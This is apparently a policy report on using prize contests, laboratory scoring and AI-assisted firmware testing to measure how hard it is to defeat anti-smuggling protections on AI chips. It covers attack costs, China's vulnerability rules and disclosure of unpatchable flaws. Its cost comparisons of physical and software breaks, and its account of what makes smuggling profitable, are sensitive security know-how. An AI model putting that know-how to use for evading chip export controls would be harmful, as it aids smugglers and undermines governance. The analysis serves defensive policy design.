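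All this assumes that capable people tried each chip. It also ignores luck, which matters a lot when each chip has been broken only once. If attackers succeeded at a constant rate, two equally strong chips would show a gap as large as one lasting three quarters and the other ten about 46% of the time. A rising prize should increase the success rate, and if the rate rises in proportion to the prize, the figure is about 17%. That is still too high to show which chip is stronger. Breaks of the other targets, the entrants' logs and the hired team's results would all have to favour the same chip.

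The delay between the breaks makes the prices harder to compare. B was broken almost two years after A, and attack tools had probably become cheaper by then, so $2.5 million may understate how hard B was to break at the time A was broken. The price could also overstate the difficulty if only one team could break B and it waited for the prize to rise. A log showing that the team's attack first worked a year before it claimed the prize would reveal such a wait.

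Regulators may have to decide before all the results are in. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version of the Chip Security Act under which the Commerce and Defense Departments would assess further protections, such as resistance to tampering, and could make them compulsory within two years. After two years, the prize in this example is $2 million, and attackers have broken A's security, but the results don't distinguish B from C.

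### Ten thousand diverted chips

If a smuggler makes $5,000 a chip, as in the earlier example, the profit on a consignment of 10,000 AI chips is $50 million before the cost of the attack. A prize that grows by $250,000 a quarter would take 50 years to match that. Even C's $4 million is only $400 a chip when spread over the consignment.

The test on ten more units therefore matters more than the prize. Suppose the attack on A ruins one chip in ten, takes four hours of work per attempt and costs $4,000 per successful unit. Suppose the attack on B is software that takes 20 minutes of labour, or $50.

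| Attack on 10,000 chips | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $750,000 | $2.5 million | At least $2.4 million |
| Repetition | $40 million | $500,000 | Unknown |
| Total | $40.75 million | $3 million | At least $2.4 million |
| Cost per chip | $4,075 | $300 | At least $240 |

A smuggler with more than about 440 chips would choose B over A, although B survived more than three times as long. Defeating A's protection would cost about 80% of the smuggler's profit, and defeating B's about 6%. The estimate for A is based on a single ruined chip, but even if the attack never ruined any, A would still cost more to defeat, at about $6.75 million in total.

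C is still the only unbroken chip, but the regulator doesn't know whether it would cost a smuggler more to defeat than A. If somebody found a software attack on C for $5 million, defeating 10,000 units might cost little more than that, about an eighth of the cost for A. A rule that approved only the unbroken chip could therefore direct buyers to the one that is cheapest to defeat in bulk.

### Laboratory scores and contest results

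Organisers can use a contest log to check a laboratory's score, because the log records most of the factors in ENISA's table. Suppose the team that broke A were experts who worked for seven months with specialised equipment and public information. Finding the attack would score 14 points (6 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment). Repeating it would add 10 points if a proficient technician could do so within a week on the same equipment. The total of 24 is "Enhanced-Basic", two levels below "High". A laboratory that had certified A as "High" would have missed this attack or misjudged its difficulty.

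Over time, such checks would show how often a "High" rating is wrong. The laboratory should submit its scores before the contest opens, so that it can't adjust them to the results. Three vendors and four breaks would give at most 12 scores to check. If eight were "High" and the contest disproved two, the estimated error rate would be at least 25%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 65%. A regulator would need several rounds to get a useful figure.

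The laboratory can also find weaknesses that the contest misses. It must consider a fixed list of attack types, whereas contestants may all try voltage faults and ignore side channels. If C survived the contest but a laboratory with design documents found a side-channel attack that scored 22, C's unclaimed $4 million would be much weaker evidence of its security. The organiser could also use the laboratory's list of attempted attacks to see which types contestants hadn't covered, and offer a bonus for those next time.

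When both methods find nothing, they provide more assurance than either alone, provided they tend to miss different flaws. Suppose half of all chips have a cheap break, a laboratory misses it 40% of the time and a contest misses it 50% of the time. Chips without a cheap break always pass both. The chance that a chip has a cheap break anyway is then

after passing the laboratory: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

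after passing both: (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If the contest can find only flaws that the laboratory would also have found, passing both leaves the chance at 29%. Hiring contestants whose backgrounds differ from those of the laboratory's staff would therefore help more than hiring more people with the same background.

### What it would cost

These are rough costs for four years of the three-vendor example, with one break tested. They use the $150 hourly rate and $30,000 chip price assumed throughout.

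| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prizes paid for A and B | $3.25 million |
| Repeating two attacks on ten chips each | $0.8 million |
| 150 chips for entrants and the hired team | $4.5 million |
| Laboratory, with $1.5 million of equipment and three staff | $5.1 million |
| Trying two methods on the other two chips | $1.2 million |
| Fees to 20 teams for their logs | $1.6 million |
| Four staff to run the programme | $4.8 million |
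| Total | about $21 million |

The organiser would also need $4 million in reserve for C. Testing the other three breaks would mainly add the cost of prizes, because all four tests could use the same chips, laboratory and staff.

That sum is more than twice the most Longview offered for its whole funding call, so a charity would struggle to pay it alone. But it is less than the $30 million IFP wants to spend on developing a guarantee processor, and about 7% of the price of 10,000 chips. Discovering a flaw after a whole generation of chips has shipped would be far more expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

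A regulator with less money could run only the first year and offer prizes only for key copying. The prizes would total at most $3 million, and the contest could still expose a very weak chip, as it did with A.

### If a vendor refuses

Organisers can run a contest on chips that anyone can buy without the vendor's agreement. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether governments, charities or other third parties could offer bounties where vendors wouldn't. In February 2026 the Fulu Foundation, which campaigns for owners' right to repair their devices, did so for Amazon's Ring cameras. It promised $10,000 to whoever could make the cameras send video to the owner's computer instead of Amazon's servers, and offered to match up to another $10,000 in donations.

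A foundation's $10,000 prize for disconnecting Ring cameras from Amazon's servers is close to a prize for defeating a governance feature, since the owner removes a restriction that the maker built in. It also shows the legal difficulty, because Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical protections, and the existing exemptions don't cover the change the foundation wants (Хакер's *За отвязку камер Ring от серверов Amazon предлагают 10 000 долларов США* (2026)). A vendor's permission would help, but NVIDIA promises only that it won't treat testing within its bounty's terms as unauthorised, and those terms exclude attacks that need physical access. A programme for AI chips would therefore need legal protection from a government.

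A government can also give vendors a reason to cooperate. CNAS proposed in December 2024 that the Commerce Department define security features and exempt exported chips that have them from new restrictions. The department could make testing another condition of the exemption, so that a vendor that withheld documents or research units would lose access to some markets. This gives a government much influence over vendors that depend on exports, but little over one that sells mostly at home.

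Vendors may object less than expected. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that it could change an AI model's answers by attacking an NVIDIA computing platform. NVIDIA said it had welcomed working with the firm (Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). NVIDIA added that the attack involved nothing new to the industry and that existing protections could block it. A company may be less welcoming to researchers who extract a key that no update can protect.

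### If the attacker is a state

A state could spend $100 million on an attack, and its laboratories won't enter a contest to win $4 million, so an unclaimed prize is almost no evidence that a chip would resist a state. If a small team claims the prize with an attack it developed for $750,000, that is strong evidence that the chip would not resist a state, which can certainly afford the same attack.

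The repetition test is still useful against such an attacker. A state could develop the method once and give it to every smuggler who works for it, who would then pay only the per-device cost. In the example, attacking 10,000 units would cost $40 million for A and $500,000 for B. These figures are upper bounds, because the state may find a cheaper method than the contestants did, but an 80-fold difference is a good reason to worry about B first.

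Longview thinks states willing to break the rules openly would probably defeat these features whatever the design. It is more hopeful that the features would work against covert attackers, who have to hide their tampering. Against these attackers, the enclosure test may matter more than the key-copying prize.

To test how well the chips would resist a state, a government would need to have its own laboratories attack them with state-level resources. It could keep the methods secret and publish only which flags the laboratories captured on each vendor's chip and the budget they had. Other governments might not believe the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build the enclosures for chips that the other side uses. Each bloc would then have a strong motive to find weaknesses in the enclosures it had built before the other side did, and to pay far more than $4 million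 for them.

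## Who would take part, and what happens when a flaw cannot be patched

The programme in the previous section pays 20 teams for their logs. An organiser could probably find that many teams for software attacks, since Pwn2Own turned people away in 2026. Far fewer people can physically attack a data-centre chip, and some of them work for governments that would rather keep their findings secret.

### Laboratories with a laser or an ion beam

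Thirty thousand people received Raspberry Pi's chip at DEF CON, but only one of the five attacks that followed used a laser and only one used an ion beam, partly because the equipment is expensive. Courdesses avoided the expense by building his own laser, but an AI chip is a harder target than a microcontroller. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so a laser spot one micrometre across hits roughly 75 of them. On an older chip with larger transistors, the same spot hits far fewer and is easier to aim.

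Renting an ion-beam machine is cheaper than buying one. Some universities and some companies that diagnose faulty chips rent them out by the hour, often with an operator. At an assumed $400 an hour, 100 hours would cost $40,000. The team would still need its own expert to decide which circuit to cut, because the operator only knows how to make the cut.

Certification laboratories have the equipment and the experts, but chip vendors are their customers. A laboratory that publicly broke a customer's chip might lose business, so some will not take part however large the prize is.

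When few physical attackers take part, an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a chip resists physical attacks. Even a hundred software teams would reveal very little about its resistance to laser attacks. The organiser should therefore report the number of entrants and the hours they spent separately for each class of attack.

### China's reporting rule and the Tianfu Cup

Any government may prefer to keep a flaw secret. For example, the tools that Peter Williams stole came from a US defence contractor. China has gone further and made rules about what its researchers must hand over.

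*Dragon Tails* (Atlantic Council, 2022) reports that by 2018 Chinese teams had dominated the best-known hacking contests and corporate bounties for at least a decade. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) reports that China's police ministry stopped researchers from travelling to foreign contests in 2017. A government notice from June 2018 told contestants to report to the police any flaws that might endanger national security, and said the product's maker should be told too. It also barred contestants from giving such information to overseas organisations (*Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

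Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The ministry shares the reports with the police and the national computer emergency team. That team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The rule also bars researchers from publishing code that demonstrates an attack. It encourages vendors to offer bounties, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

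Under the 48-hour rule, the Chinese government may learn of a flaw two days after an organiser outside China reports it to a chipmaker that does business in China. The rule covers "network products", which would presumably include an AI server. A method for defeating a location check could then reach China, the country the check is supposed to keep chips out of, before anyone has had time to respond.

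China also has many people capable of finding flaws. The Atlantic Council counted 45 to 56 hacking contests there in each of three recent years. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 Chinese companies supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, about 40 times as many as Pwn2Own Berlin produced in 2026. These figures cover software, so they don't show how many Chinese laboratories can attack a chip with a laser.

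The Tianfu Cup, which began as China's alternative to Pwn2Own, shows that contest results can stop being public. It paid $1.9 million in 2021 for attacks on products such as Windows, iOS and Chrome (Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*). After a two-year break, it returned in January 2026 under the police ministry, with a prize pool of about $140,000. Its website blocked visitors from outside China, and no results became public, according to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*.

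There is some evidence that earlier findings reached state hackers. Google reported in 2019 that a flaw from the first Tianfu Cup closely resembled one used in a campaign against Uyghurs (Insurance Journal, 2025). In files apparently leaked from the Chinese security company i-Soon, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for flaws that contestants had found.

An international programme would therefore have few entrants from China, although China is the most likely destination for smuggled chips. Researchers there may have more motive to attack these chips than anyone else, and their results may never become public. If a chip survives an open contest, that is evidence only that it can resist the people who were free to enter.

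### Bounties under machine-written reports

AI systems could make up for some of the missing entrants, at least in software, but their first large effect on bounties was to overwhelm the people who read the reports. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty on 1 February 2026 because of worthless AI-written reports. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking reports in late March.

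Google paused part of its open-source bounty on 1 October, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*). The pause applies to new reports of product flaws, and Google promised an update by the first quarter of 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*).

AI-written reports may also be why Intel suspended its bounty in September, but that is a guess. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* raised the possibility because other projects were receiving so many of them. Downing thought AI might matter less for hardware and firmware. AMD's bounty page also showed its programme as suspended, though the platform can suspend programmes automatically.

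At curl, the quality of reports improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a developer's post from April, says that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that nearly all of them involved AI. Yet developers confirmed 15–16% as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Ending the payments may have driven off people who sent junk hoping for money. But the AI tools had also improved, so curl's experience can't show which change mattered more.

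A chip contest would have less trouble with junk reports if it accepted only captured flags. Anyone can generate a convincing report about a nonexistent flaw, but text alone can't produce a switched-off chip's signature on another computer. The organiser's staff would spend a few minutes checking each claim instead of days.

### What AI systems have found in firmware

The best evidence on firmware concerns EDK II, the open-source code on which most server firmware is based. Server firmware is the first software to run when a server starts. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 2026) described a flaw that an internal AI model had found in EDK II.

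Google's AI-based review system had found the same flaw in May, and Anthropic's model found it independently in early September from the source code alone. Google's engineers then used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was on, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). An attacker has to reach the server over the network as it starts up and know which version of the firmware it runs, both of which are easy for the server's owner.

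This was a flaw in the server's firmware, so it doesn't show that an AI system could defeat secure boot on the AI chip itself. But it is close to the kind of break that a governance feature has to withstand. A rising prize depends on Ozment's assumption that different searchers tend to find the same flaws. This case supports that assumption, because the error had been in the code since April 2008 and two AI systems found it within about four months of each other.

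AI systems have also helped people get past a hardware protection. In the spring of 2026, the security company Calif built an attack on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip in five days. Apple had spent almost five years developing the chip's Memory Integrity Enforcement protection. Anthropic's Mythos model helped find the two flaws the attack used, but getting past the protection took human expertise (HWSW's *Rávilágított a Mythos a macOS gyenge pontjára*). Calif's head said the model was mainly good at reapplying known kinds of attack.

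None of these cases involved a laser or a voltage fault. AI systems may help plan such experiments and analyse the measurements, but someone still has to open the chip and align the equipment.

### The same AI budget for every vendor

An AI system can give each vendor's firmware the same amount of attention, which is very hard to arrange with human testers. The organiser would run one model on each vendor's firmware with the same instructions, tools and budget. Each run would start afresh, so the order of testing wouldn't matter.

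Based on Anthropic's figures, this could be cheap. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw (PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new AI model has found thousands of vulnerabilities*). If "several dozen" means 36, each finding cost about $550. The 70 or so findings needed to detect a twofold difference between two products would then cost about $39,000. Human labour would cost $23.4 million at the rate assumed earlier.

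That comparison favors the AI system, because OpenBSD is a large body of ordinary software, the findings vary in severity, and well-protected firmware may contain only a handful of flaws. Anthropic's wider claims also call for caution. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* points out that its "thousands" of severe flaws were an extrapolation from 198 reports that people had checked. In about 90% of those, the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. A test across 7,000 open-source projects found ways to crash about 600 of them, but only ten severe flaws.

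The organiser should therefore count the runs that capture a flag and ignore written findings. Suppose each of two vendors' firmware gets 1,000 runs at $20 each:

| | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that capture the flag | 12 | 3 |
| AI cost per capture | about $1,670 | about $6,670 |

If both were equally easy for this model to break, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The result is significant at the 5% level even if all 12 captures used the same flaw, because it measures how often the model succeeds. It doesn't show how often a human expert or a different model would succeed.

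For a fair comparison, the organiser should give the model the same kind of material for every vendor, as well as an equal budget, because a model does better when it can read the source code. IBM's *Anthropic's most powerful AI raises the stakes for cybersecurity* reports that Mythos can analyse compiled code without the source. That makes it practical to include closed firmware, as long as vendors supply it unencrypted.

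Vendors may also have had unequal access to the model. NVIDIA and Google were among the named partners that got Mythos early to check their own products. AMD and Intel were not named, although they may have been among the roughly 40 others that got access. A vendor that has already run the model and fixed the flaws it found will look stronger in the test. Part of that advantage is real, because the fixes also protect against smugglers who use the same model once it is widely available. Repeating the test with a model that no vendor has used would show how much of the advantage remains.

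### How quickly a measured cost goes out of date

Microsoft began using Mythos around April 2026. It fixed 79 flaws in its products in March and 966 in September. If attackers can use similar tools, a software attack priced in March might have cost far less to develop by September. But fixing hundreds of flaws also removes the cheapest ones, so the cost may later rise again. The post about curl mentions a suggestion that AI discoveries will level off within a few years, as happened with fuzzing, an older method that feeds programs malformed inputs.

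Estimates of development cost will probably go out of date faster than estimates of per-device cost. If the cost of finding software attacks halved every year, the $2.5 million for chip B in the three-vendor example would fall to $625,000 after two years. The $4,000 per unit for chip A would change much less, because most of it is the cost of ruined chips. The per-unit cost could still fall sharply if an AI system found a software attack that replaced the physical one.

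A regulator should date every published figure and name the AI tools the attackers used. Repeating the fixed-budget test each year on the same firmware would show how fast the cost of an attack is falling. Smugglers can keep a chip offline and on its old firmware, so the organiser should retest old versions as well as the latest.

### When the flaw is in chips already sold

Contests normally keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. Pwn2Own, for example, gives vendors 90 days. This doesn't work for a flaw like the one in the first Xbox One's boot ROM, because no update can remove it from chips already sold. Zrahia notes that a software flaw loses its value on the legal market once a patch appears, while its value on the black market declines as people install the patch. A flaw that can't be patched stays valuable until the chips are obsolete.

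An organiser could publish such a flaw at once, keep it secret for a long time, or tell only the regulator:

| | Immediate publication | Long embargo | Private notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Can copy the method | Have to find it themselves, unless it leaks | As with an embargo, but may face more inspections |
| Buyers | Can respond at once | Keep buying a weak chip unknowingly | Depend on the regulator to act |
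| Researchers | Get credit immediately | Wait for credit and may want more money | May never get credit and may distrust the government |

Publishing an attack saves a smuggler the cost of developing it, so publication does more harm when development is a larger share of the total cost. For 10,000 units, publication would cut a smuggler's total cost from $40.75 million to $40 million for chip A, and from $3 million to $500,000 for chip B.

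It would also make smaller smuggling operations profitable. At a profit of $5,000 a chip before the cost of the attack, a smuggler who has to develop the attack needs more than 750 units of A, or about 500 of B, to make money overall. Once the method is public, a smuggler who already has the equipment can profit from even one chip. But publication also lets honest buyers and inspectors respond, and lets other vendors check whether they use the same faulty component.

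An embargo works only while the flaw stays secret. The EDK II flaw had leaked by October, about five months after Google found it. Developers merged a fix into the shared code on 15 October, but the fixed firmware listed by the server maker HPE is dated 11 to 13 November (AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026)). If a flaw has a 20% chance of leaking or being rediscovered in each half-year, it has about a 50% chance of staying secret for 18 months and about a 17% chance of staying secret for four years. An embargo that lasts until the vendor can sell a revised chip is therefore much more realistic than one that lasts until the old chips are obsolete.

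If the organiser tells the regulator privately, the regulator can increase inspections or stop accepting attestation from that model without giving smugglers the method. But the regulator's government may also have an intelligence service that would like to use the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso think China's intelligence service almost certainly evaluates the flaws it receives for offensive use. Foreign researchers and vendors could reasonably suspect another government of doing the same, even if it promised not to.

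A combination would avoid the worst of these problems. The regulator would get the full details immediately. The vendor would get them soon afterwards, once the regulator had prepared for the possibility that China's 48-hour rule applied. Within a few weeks, the organiser would announce which chip was broken, which flag was captured and roughly how much it would cost to break each further unit, but not the method. It would publish the method when a revised chip went on sale or after 18 months, whichever came first, or sooner if smugglers were already using the method.

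Even a brief announcement helps attackers, because it tells them which chip has a flaw to find. But staying silent would make the comparison misleading. If a prize that had been won were still listed as unclaimed, buyers would mistake a broken chip for a secure one.

### Legal protection

Contestants need to know the disclosure terms before they start. Thubron reports in *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty* that AMD banned discussion of out-of-scope reports only after the researcher who found the flaw in its updater had published his findings. An organiser should give each entrant a contract that neither side can change after registration.

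Section 1201 of US copyright law, which complicates the Ring camera prize, has an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. The Librarian of Congress reconsiders it every three years, and the current version expires in October 2027, so a four-year programme would outlast it. The exemption covers bypassing a protection but not distributing tools for doing so. Defeating secure boot on the organiser's chip is probably allowed, but publishing a program that removes a licence check may not be.

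US export controls restrict some software and know-how for breaking into computers. They generally don't apply to published information or to reports sent to whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw. An embargoed report about a flaw that nobody can fix may fit neither exception, especially if a contestant sends it to a foreign teammate. The organiser could also need a licence to ship restricted AI chips to contestants abroad. Having contestants work in a shared laboratory would avoid shipping the chips, but foreign visitors might still need permission to see controlled technical information.

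Such controls can reduce reporting even when they have another purpose. *Dragon Tails*, which Cary and Del Rosso cite, found that foreign companies reported significantly fewer vulnerabilities after the United States put them on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A government that sponsors a contest should therefore issue a licence for sharing findings within it, and promise in writing not to prosecute entrants who follow the rules. Entrants from countries with their own reporting laws would still have to ask their governments for permission.
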